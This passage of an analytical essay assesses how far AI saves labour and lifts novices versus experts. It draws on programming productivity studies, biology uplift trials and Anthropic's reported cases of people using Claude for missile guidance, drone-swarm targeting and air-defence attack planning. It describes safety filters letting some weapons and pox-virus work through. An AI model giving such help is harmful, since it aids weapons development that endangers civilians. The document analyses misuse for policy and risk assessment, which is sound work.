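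The same reasoning in reverse favours small teams. Suppose that each colleague takes up one per cent of a person's working time, so that everyone in the missile team of 20 loses 19 per cent. If AI reduces the work by the factor of 1.8 from the example, before checking, the team shrinks to just under 10 people instead of 11, because those who remain lose only about 9 per cent. The overall factor rises from 1.8 to about 2.1. This extra saving is worthwhile, but it would probably be smaller in real organisations, which divide people into groups so that most pairs never need to meet.

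Brooks also proposed building a team around one excellent programmer, with everybody else in support. AI agents can now fill many of the supporting roles, but the programmer has to spend time directing them. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

Some of the conversations that AI replaces were useful. One Anthropic employee said that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping a colleague get a script running, and regretted that people now ask Claude instead. People often pass on tacit knowledge while doing such favours. A programme that replaces these favours with AI may work faster now but have fewer people who understand the whole machine in ten years.

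### Weak links

Person-years also leave out the quality of the work, and a weapon with excellent guidance but an unreliable motor is unreliable. The economist Michael Kremer built a model around this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Unlike in most economic models, a firm in Kremer's model can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones, because the product's value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step ruins the rest.

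When AI makes some steps of a project more reliable, the experts who handle the remaining steps, such as a metallurgist or test engineer, can become more valuable to the organisation. Suppose that a weapon works only if five steps all succeed, and that four of them each succeed 90 per cent of the time. An expert who raises the fifth from 80 to 90 per cent adds about 6.6 percentage points to the chance that the weapon works. If AI raises the success rate of the other four to 99 per cent, the same expert adds about 9.6 points.

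The effect reverses if AI makes the other steps easier but less reliable. If each of those four steps has a 70 per cent chance of success, the expert adds only 2.4 percentage points to the chance that the weapon works, and it will usually fail whoever works on the fifth step. A group that uses AI because it has no programmers, and so has nobody to review the code, may well be in this position.

The O-ring logic is weaker when failed attempts can be thrown away and repeated, which is possible with software but not with a warhead or a prototype aircraft. A programmer can have an agent write the same module fifty times and keep the version that passes the tests, so a model that is right only one time in ten may be good enough.

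### Cheaper work and new projects

Saving labour may not reduce the number of staff, because organisations often want more of a kind of work when it becomes cheaper. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have been done, so counting them as four years of labour saved would overstate how much smaller the team could have been.

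Anthropic's growth also shows that a company can use AI for most of its programming and still hire thousands of people. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), an article on the company's IPO filing, reports that Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. Its revenue grew much faster than its staff. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million over twelve months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. This does not measure how productive the engineers became, because revenue also depends on demand and computing power.

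The AI's work is not free either. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of Anthropic's internal Claude usage, at customer prices, overtook the company's monthly spending on staff (excluding pay in shares) in April 2026. Those prices are presumably higher than Anthropic's own computing costs, but an outside organisation working the same way would have to pay them, so it might need fewer people without spending less.

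### Anthropic and Google DeepMind in autumn 2026

AI companies are a good place to look for large savings in labour, because much of their work is software and their staff have the best models. According to Anthropic's filing, its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to the end of September 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions in September.

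This is a measure of volume. Infobae points out that the filing does not define a contribution or report how much of the code is used without human changes. In its June essay, Anthropic gave a lower figure of 8 times for the second quarter, and called even that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The two figures may not be comparable, since the essay describes the typical engineer and counts only code merged into the company's codebase, while the filing gives an average. A few people running very large numbers of agents could raise the average a great deal.

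Broader measures give smaller numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In its August risk report, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

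Amdahl's law can reconcile the last two figures. If AI made some tasks 4 times faster but the work as a whole less than 2 times faster, those tasks accounted for less than two-thirds of the original work. This inference is rough because the figures come from different months and research also has to wait for computers to finish experiments. But as the formula predicts, the figure is largest for the narrowest task and smallest for the whole enterprise.

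*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on a model it released in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. The Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises the figures. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human edits. Engineers handed 11.9 per cent of changes over completely to an agent in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

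The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the labour it saves. An engineer who has to understand and correct an AI-written change may save some of the time it would have taken to write it, or very little.

DeepMind based its finding partly on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists. It also tracked an index of its models' performance on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, about 30 per cent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon did better than the trend, which DeepMind attributed to extra investment and computing power.

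Anthropic reports a factor of 45 for code, while DeepMind reports no measurable factor. Most of the difference comes from what the two companies measured. Anthropic's estimate for its research as a whole is less than 2, which is much closer to DeepMind's result than to Anthropic's figure for code.

DeepMind's leadership has since sounded more positive. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, told the Financial Times in late November that AI models' help in improving their successors was driving the recent leap in the laboratory's models' capabilities. Google had released several new models by then, so the situation may have changed since the October report. But the change in tone is smaller than it looks, because Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was already saying in October that Gemini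 models were helping to create the next Gemini. Mathur's article gives no figure for the speed-up. If it were around 30 per cent, executives could easily notice it over several releases, even though a statistical test on a few months of data could easily miss it.

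## Whether AI helps experts or beginners more

The engineers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were highly skilled before they had AI, so the labour they save is weak evidence about an organisation with no programmers. Two hypotheses lead to opposite predictions about such an organisation. The *levelling* hypothesis is that beginners gain most, because a model gives them what experts already know. The *expertise* hypothesis is that experts gain most and pull further ahead, because a model is most useful to someone who can pose the right problem and recognise a wrong answer.

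A proper test measures the performance of both beginners and experts, with and without AI. AI narrows the skill gap if it improves beginners' performance more than experts'. None of the main biology experiments gave AI to experts, so none of them is a complete test.

Even a complete set of ratios could mislead. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of building a working device from 1 to 4 per cent and an expert's from 40 to 80 per cent. By ratio, AI has narrowed the gap between them, because the beginner's uplift is 4 and the expert's is 2. But the expert's chance has risen by 40 percentage points and the beginner's by only 3, and 96 in 100 beginners still fail. For proliferation, the number of groups that end up with a working device matters more than either ratio.

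### Trials in the workplace

Early evidence favoured the levelling hypothesis, that AI helps beginners more than experts. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Beginners gained most, and the most skilled staff gained little. But customer support suits the hypothesis unusually well, because the same problems recur, records of old conversations show how good staff solved them, and the customer soon reveals whether an answer worked. Engineers working on a new weapon seldom have any of these advantages.

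Results for programmers were more mixed. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) cites an early experiment in which programmers finished tasks substantially faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and field studies in which the gains depended heavily on the setting. The best-known contrary result comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

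Developers spent some of the extra time reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions. A developer with five years on a project also has a lot of knowledge about it that is missing from a model given the code for the first time, so the model has less to add. Expertise therefore did not guarantee a gain. But the trial included no beginners, so it can't show that they would have done better.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI and the new ones about 4 per cent faster, but both margins of error included no effect (METR, 2026). METR thinks the true gains were larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also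 cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation further. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that recent models do speed developers up materially.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median reported gain was 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. METR suspects the two differ because people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Those who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains, which suggests that skill with AI matters as well as skill in the job. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly the developers in the 2025 study had misjudged theirs. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts.

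One METR researcher tried to avoid self-reports altogether. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's figure of 8 times as much merged code per person and asked what it implied about research output. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks. Under that assumption, researchers who spend half their time coding can at most double their output, and therefore at most double their code, however fast coding becomes. Eight times as much code means that they have changed the mix and now write code they would once have done without. Kwa used a formula from economics that allows for this, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

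U = M^β

Here U is the uplift to the researcher, M is the factor by which code output rose, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The main weakness of Kwa's estimate is that AI-written code may be longer for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this with a value from the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa settles on a central figure of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. That figure is compatible with Anthropic's figure of less than 2 for its research as a whole, since research also depends on computing power.

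Skilled programmers therefore seem to have gone from losing time with AI in early 2025 to gaining a good deal from it by mid-2026, but none of these studies compares them with beginners. A Harvard Business School study, described in an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, comes closer. It looked at 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but workers whose skills were far from the field did 13 per cent worse than the field's experts at carrying out the task. The gap would presumably have been wider without AI, so the result also gives the levelling hypothesis some support.

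When AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts at one stage of a project, it can also make experts scarcer at the next. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites measurements of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individuals were producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. If beginners can now write code that only experts can check, an organisation with few experts will soon have more code than they can check.

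### Experiments in biology

Researchers worried about biological weapons have directly tested whether AI can substitute for training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for which the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five safe tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

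Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hindered people, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a benefit. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

The partial results were more favourable to AI. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They devised that analysis after the planned one proved too weak, so it deserves less trust.

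The AI group fell behind only at the final step of a DNA-assembly task, for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI requested their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. A trained biologist would probably have caught some of those errors, which illustrates the expertise hypothesis.

Few people had expected so little uplift. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected predictions from 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of participants would finish with AI and 12 per cent without. The 17 virologists were furthest off, predicting 40 per cent with AI and 30 per cent without. That could be chance in so small a group, or it could be because people who have a skill often forget how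 hard it was to learn. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of an AI group to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Those figures may be too low, since Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasts.

Results were very different in a study where novices worked only on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems that ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to over 17 per cent with several AI models. The paper reports this as "4.16×" more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The ratio of success rates, which is how Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift, is about 3.4.

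Experts had taken four of the eight tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10 per cent without AI and 41 per cent with it, while experts scored 31 per cent. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The comparison shows that a novice with a model can now answer questions that used to require an expert, but not that AI has closed the gap between novices and experts, because an expert could use the model too. Models alone also averaged 41 per cent on the pathogen test, so an expert could have matched the novices by copying a model's answers.

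The novices often made the models' answers worse. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 per cent and novices using models scored 25 per cent. Participants were also overconfident. Those with AI who said they were completely certain were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for equally certain participants without AI.

AI gave no advantage on one virology task. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. This suggests that much of AI's help on other tasks was in finding information, but the result is hard to interpret because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests.

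The remaining experiment took place at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task using harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. The paper's final count after a second attempt is four and three, but its description of the second attempts implies four and two. Experts also briefly helped anyone who got stuck, which supplied a little of the skill the researchers wanted to measure.

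### Why screens and laboratory benches give different answers

| Study | People | AI models | Work | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced programmers | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Their own software projects | 19% more time | Baseline |
| METR, second trial | 57 experienced programmers | Tools of late 2025 | Their own software projects | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) | Baseline |
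| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Laboratory | 3 of 5 finished first time | 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 | Laboratory | 5.2% finished | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly the same generation | Computer | Over 17% correct | About 5% |

The two larger biology studies used models of the same generation, so better models don't explain why novices gained so much more at a computer than in a laboratory. The difference arises mostly because a novice can score well on a written test just by passing on the model's answer, while in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the instructions with real equipment, notice when something looks wrong and decide what to change. A wrong step in an experiment can also waste several days, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses one mark.

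Some of what novices lack is also easier to show than to write down. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. While preparing the Los Alamos study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept directing people to a red button on machines that didn't have one. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that text-only tests reward plausible descriptions, but a novice in the lab can lose hours to a mistake that the AI states confidently.

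The way Active Site scored its trial also affected the result. Participants had to complete all three core tasks to succeed, and two of those tasks were rarely completed in either group, so help with growing cells could do little to raise the overall success rate. Amdahl's law describes the same bottleneck effect for time instead of success.

Poor use of the models may also explain part of the result. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. But participants who used the models more heavily were no more successful at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots would not obviously have helped the others.

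All the biology results predate the models now in use. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones. Active Site's 5.2 per cent figure dates from mid-2025 and is a poor guide to what novices could do today. Some of the obstacles should already be smaller. Wrong DNA sequences come from gaps in knowledge, and Hong and colleagues point to newer specialised models that make far fewer of these errors. Novices' manual skills in the lab will improve more slowly.

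### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The help that better AI models can give with lab work depends on how much of the missing skill people can put into words. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people can put most of the skill that matters into words. They also argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

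They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb as proof that a determined person can master difficult practical work from written sources. They also questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. From cases like these, they listed the elements that make a technical project succeed, and they argue that a model can describe those elements in words.

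*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in a Georgetown University journal, takes the opposite view. She observes that people have been predicting since the 1980s that some new technology would let untrained people make biological weapons. Synthetic biology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR prompted such warnings before AI did. She argues that people without a grounding in the field can't tell whether a model's instructions are right, and that even perfect instructions don't give them the manual skill or the experience to adapt a method to their own equipment.

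She also accuses her opponents of conveniently defining tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that nobody has yet written down. Under that definition, a model solves the problem by writing them down. But some of a scientist's skill is unconscious, and two people who work side by side can pass it on without either noticing. That kind of knowledge leaves little trace in the text that models learn from.

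The Norwegian case is hard to reconcile with this position. The bomber had no experienced team and no organisation with good habits, yet his bomb worked. An attacker who needs only one crude success can do without most of the collective knowledge that a Soviet production plant required. Active Site's trial gives Brent and McKelvey some further support. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, although specialists had thought that people mostly learn such work from a mentor.

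Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has good answers, however. Mistakes probably matter less with explosives than with living material. One successful bomber is also weak evidence about how many others tried and failed. Brent and McKelvey assessed text from conversations they held themselves, whereas a novice might have asked worse questions, and nobody tested the models' guidance in a laboratory. When novices in Active Site's trial relied on models to choose materials, they often requested the wrong ones.

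She adds that most assessments cover only the first stage of developing a weapon. An agent in a test tube must still be produced in quantity, stabilised and tested, and each stage needs different skills. Both the virology conversations and Active Site's trial cover only the early part of this process. Her account is the better guide for a state that wants a reliable weapon in quantity, but Brent and McKelvey's warning is harder to dismiss for a small group that would settle for something crude.

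Repeating Active Site's trial with current models would help settle the question. If novices failed in 2025 mainly because the models gave them wrong information, many more should now finish. The number should hardly change if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill and the ability to spot problems.

### Experts as the earlier warning

Such a repeat would still measure only novices, and there is a good argument that novices benefit late. When a model gets better at biology, people who know what to ask and can discard the bad answers benefit first. People with partial training who are stuck on one particular problem benefit next. A complete novice benefits only once the model can make up for nearly everything the person lacks. A government that waits for novices to succeed in a trial may therefore find that trained people have been using the same ability for a year or more. Past attackers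 were often trained, too. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology, and American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

Novices far outnumber experts, which matters a great deal for the threat from lone attackers but little for military programmes. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass death. A country of 300 million people then contains 300 of them, but if it has 200,000 biologists with doctorates, the expected number among those biologists is 0.2. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal danger. A state doesn't need to find biologists who want to kill, because it can hire biologists and hide the purpose of the work from them, as the Soviet Union did.

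Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse provides rough evidence on whether AI helps experts or beginners more. It describes five worrying uses of Claude in biology, all by working scientists. They were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and several were doing research for state programmes. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In one case, virologists asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, but Claude later helped edit the group's research papers. Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Filters restricted that work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. A user of the much stronger Claude Opus 5 had it draft an entire grant application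 on pox viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The last two cases involved computer-aided design of venom and toxin molecules, mostly for stated medical purposes. Claude's filters let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to assess specialists' original research.

These cases fit the claim that experts benefit more from AI, and sooner. The scientists were using models to plan original research, while the novices in Active Site's trial were struggling to request the right materials. More capable models also seem to have given more help, progressing from clerical work to a complete proposal.

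The cases are weaker evidence of how much AI helped. A virologist can write a grant application without AI, so Claude acted as a force multiplier by saving time, perhaps several weeks. Anthropic could read the messages but could not see whether anyone's experiments went faster. The absence of novices means little, because Anthropic chose the cases as illustrations and its filters are strictest on the requests a novice would be likely to make. Anthropic does not treat the cases as signs of an imminent threat. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

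Only a controlled trial could measure the gain to experts. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site study, argues in an essay for METR (2026) that researchers should start designing such trials now. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models during it. A trial with experts would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and research with possible military uses needs closer supervision.

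Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do, so two groups of them may be unequal from the start. Researchers can avoid this problem by having each expert do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, with half of the experts starting with AI. In METR's programming trials, each developer also did some tasks with AI and some without. But by late 2025 many of those developers were no longer willing to do the tasks without AI, and the ones who refused were probably those whom AI helped most. As experts gain more from AI, it becomes harder to recruit them for trials that require working without it.

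## Weapons engineering with AI: recorded cases and simulated tests

The evidence on weapons engineering comes from recorded cases of people trying to build weapons with AI, and from tests of AI models working alone in a simulator. A trial comparing engineers who built weapons with AI to engineers who built them without it would be hard to justify or publish.

Anthropic is the main source of both the recorded cases and the simulated tests. Its September 2026 report on misuse describes six cases of conventional-weapons work. In two, people used Claude to buy goods or collect intelligence. In the other four, they used it to develop weapons: guided missiles in Yemen, a drone swarm in Russia and, in China, a defence against torpedoes and a program for planning attacks on air defences.

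### The rocket makers in Yemen

The cell in northern Yemen was working on three weapons at once: a guided rocket with a flight computer of the kind found in a phone, a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The National notes that such glide vehicles are usually the work of only a few leading militaries.

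The members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write the software that steers and steadies a vehicle in flight. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the new code. Anthropic compares this to a lead engineer delegating work to a small team. The comparison seems fair, because the members decided what to build and gave Claude much of the work that a lead would give to junior programmers.

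That included some of the checking. A second copy of the same model is easy to use as a reviewer, but it probably misses some of the same errors as the copy that wrote the code, and it can't inspect the rocket. When the cell test-fired a guided rocket, the test appears to have failed. Within hours, the members asked Claude what had gone wrong. They may have had nobody better to ask, though Anthropic could see only their questions to Claude, not any conversations they had with one another.

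Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, and it describes no test of the two larger missiles. Those may have been little more than ambitions, since the cell could specify a range of 2,000 kilometres without being able to achieve it. But before Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built a set of simulation tools that runs without Claude.

It is harder to say how much Claude helped. Anthropic doesn't say how long the work took or how many programmers it would otherwise have needed. Part of the job was adapting an open-source autopilot to the cell's own flight computer. This partly supports Clive Robinson's objection that anyone can get guidance code without AI. But the cell still needed somebody to make that code work on its hardware, and it gave that job to Claude. The right comparison is with a cell that had the same rocket and free autopilot but no AI, and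 nobody knows how far such a cell would have got.

The answer also depends on who these people were. The National places them in territory held by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls Yemen's capital. Gulf News' *Yemen weapons cell used Claude to develop missile software* reports that Anthropic did not link the cell to a named organisation and that nobody has independently verified the technical claims. If the cell belonged to the Houthis, it was part of a force that the Middle East Institute estimates at 350,000 people. *Assessing the Houthi War Effort Since October 2023* describes how Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the Lebanese group Hezbollah closely mentored that force. Houthi forces were also hitting or narrowly missing ships with ballistic missiles from hundreds of kilometres away before any of the activity Anthropic describes.

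A cell with access to those mentors could presumably have asked them for guidance software. If so, Claude saved the cell time or made it less dependent on Iran. But Iranian support may have become less reliable. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, reported that the Iranian port at the start of the Houthi supply line was under sustained bombardment, and software is one of the few things the Houthis can replace without a ship.

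Some later reporting has tried to connect the case to actual attacks. In October 2026 Houthi missiles struck the airport in Riyadh, reportedly with a range and accuracy that surprised Saudi Arabia. UA.News' *Anthropic says Houthis used Claude to develop missiles*, a second-hand account, notes that nobody has established whether Claude played any part. Anthropic has published nothing that supports such a link, and the only test it describes apparently failed.

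### A drone swarm, a torpedo defence and a war planner

The people behind the Russian drone project were more like a small software business than an arms maker. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers who mixed civilian and military work. It linked nine accounts to them, eight of which contained only ordinary freelance jobs. They had ties to a regional university and said they had funding from the defence ministry and two state technology funds, but Anthropic could not confirm the funding.

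The team wanted to build a swarm of attack drones that would share information and keep working when some were lost. The software could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The team had Claude Code write and test the programs and save them directly into the project's files. Work began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity only up to August, a period of at most about three and a half months. By the end, the team had run the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic describes no swarm flight.

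This case shows AI widening what a few programmers can attempt more than it shows AI replacing missing programmers, since the team evidently had people who could program. The project needed machine vision, radio location, sound detection and low-level chip programming, and few small teams have a specialist in each. A general programmer with an AI agent can at least produce a first version of each part. It is unknown whether those versions would have worked together in the air.

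One of the Chinese cases involved the user who had Claude write a naval proposal of more than 200 pages and then criticise it as a hostile reviewer would. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell the navy a system for intercepting torpedoes. Claude also drafted a specification for the part of the system that aims and times the response, wrote some of its software, and used public information to compare the design with American systems.

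The specification was meant to win a manufacturer's approval, after which the system could move on to certification and operational testing. Anthropic does not report that it was approved. It says Claude shortened the work on documents and sped up the usual cycle of human review, but it gives no times. An arms manufacturer can employ people to write proposals, so this looks like a saving of staff and time, which could still matter to a navy waiting for the system. But Claude's review of a draft is only a guess at what the real reviewers would have thought.

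The other Chinese user was a military researcher whom Anthropic linked to several institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army. The researcher used Claude to build a suite of about 16 modules for planning how to jam or attack an opponent's air defences. The suite estimated what the opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work, then ranked the targets and assigned aircraft to them over a campaign of several days. Partway through the work, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and major air bases.

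Claude worked on everything from the underlying calculations to the screens a planner would see, and the suite went through 12 versions. This project seems to have come closest of the four to a finished product, probably because it needed no hardware beyond computers. The suite's usefulness depends on accurate figures for real radars and missiles, which a military institute may have but Claude mostly lacks. Anthropic reports no sign that any unit adopted the suite. The user had connected it to a separate AI model running on an internal network, so losing access to Claude did not necessarily end the project.

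### Hardware and expertise came first

Most importantly, the people in all four cases already had the weapons hardware and understood it, so no case involves a beginner who obtained a weapon by asking a chatbot. The Yemeni cell had a rocket, the Russians had boards and simulators, and the two Chinese users worked in or near institutions that specialize in weapons.

The cases are more consistent than they first appear, because in each one people who understood the weapon gave AI the programming and the paperwork. That fits both the arithmetic of team size and the view that trained people benefit from a model before beginners do. Only the Yemeni cell looks as if it might have been unable to do the project without AI. The others are mostly examples of AI increasing what an already capable group could do.

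GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), written by Akash Shah for a research network on extremism and technology, calls the Yemen case the first publicly documented one at this scale in which a non-state group replaced an engineering team with a commercial AI coding agent. Shah argues that such groups have usually lacked people qualified to build advanced software, and that the cell used Claude to get around the shortage. He also cites the Russian freelancers, and thinks the two cases hint at a larger pattern because unrelated non-state teams, in different regions and conflicts, independently turned to the same kind of tool when they lacked specialists. Armed groups often copy one another's tactics, so more may do the same.

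The first half of this argument is fairly strong, but the claim that AI replaced an engineering team needs qualifying. AI replaced only the software part of the team. The engineers who understood the rocket were still there, and the one known product appears to have failed its test. Shah also describes the purpose as improving the precision and range of ballistic missiles. Guidance software can improve precision, but range depends mainly on the motor and the airframe, and Anthropic does not credit Claude with work on either.

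The evidence for a pattern is weaker. Anthropic chose both cases for its report because they were notable, so they are little evidence of how common such cases are. The Russian freelancers were programmers by trade, and Anthropic's account does not show that they used Claude because they could not find specialists. The label "non-state" is also less informative for the Yemeni cell if it worked for a movement that governs a capital city and has had years of foreign military training. More groups will probably try this, mainly because the tools are cheap and the need is common, and these two cases are a weaker reason to expect it.

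### What an AI company can and cannot see

Governments, United Nations panels and private investigators have usually learned about weapons programmes of this kind from public sources and recovered hardware. Investigators who examine wreckage know that the weapon flew, but they may never learn who wrote its code. Anthropic can see someone writing the code, but usually can't tell whether the weapon flies. Nobody has yet publicly identified a weapon whose software came from one of these accounts.

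The company also sees the AI's share of the work far more clearly than the human share. Its records include every line Claude wrote, but a week that an engineer spent at a workbench appears only as a gap between messages. An account based on such records will tend to overstate the AI's importance, even if everyone involved is careful. TechRadar reported a similar complaint from outside experts, who thought the hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 had involved more human work than the company suggested.

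Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel ones it has found. It does not say how many other people tried to develop weapons with Claude and gave up without attracting attention, so the published cases can't show how often projects that use AI get this far. If four groups out of a hundred did, that would suggest that AI seldom gets a weapons project very far, whereas four out of five would suggest nearly the opposite.

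Successes can also go unseen. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with any company, and a group that Anthropic has banned may continue with another model or with tools it has already built. The lack of any known fielded weapon is therefore only mild evidence that none of these projects succeeded. It is also early to judge, because all the activity dates from the nine months before September 2026 and weapons projects usually take years.

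Anthropic has conflicting interests. It sells AI and may want to show that its product can do an engineer's job, and it uses its weapons research to argue for protecting democracies' lead in computer chips. But it also makes an embarrassing admission in the report, that its filters blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests and let others through. The basic facts, such as which tasks people gave to Claude, are probably right, but the judgements about who the people were and how much they gained deserve less confidence. An independent missile engineer could assess much of the guidance software's quality by reading the code, but Anthropic has, understandably, described it without publishing it. Most public comment has so far come from specialists in terrorism and computer security.

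### Boko Haram's AI units

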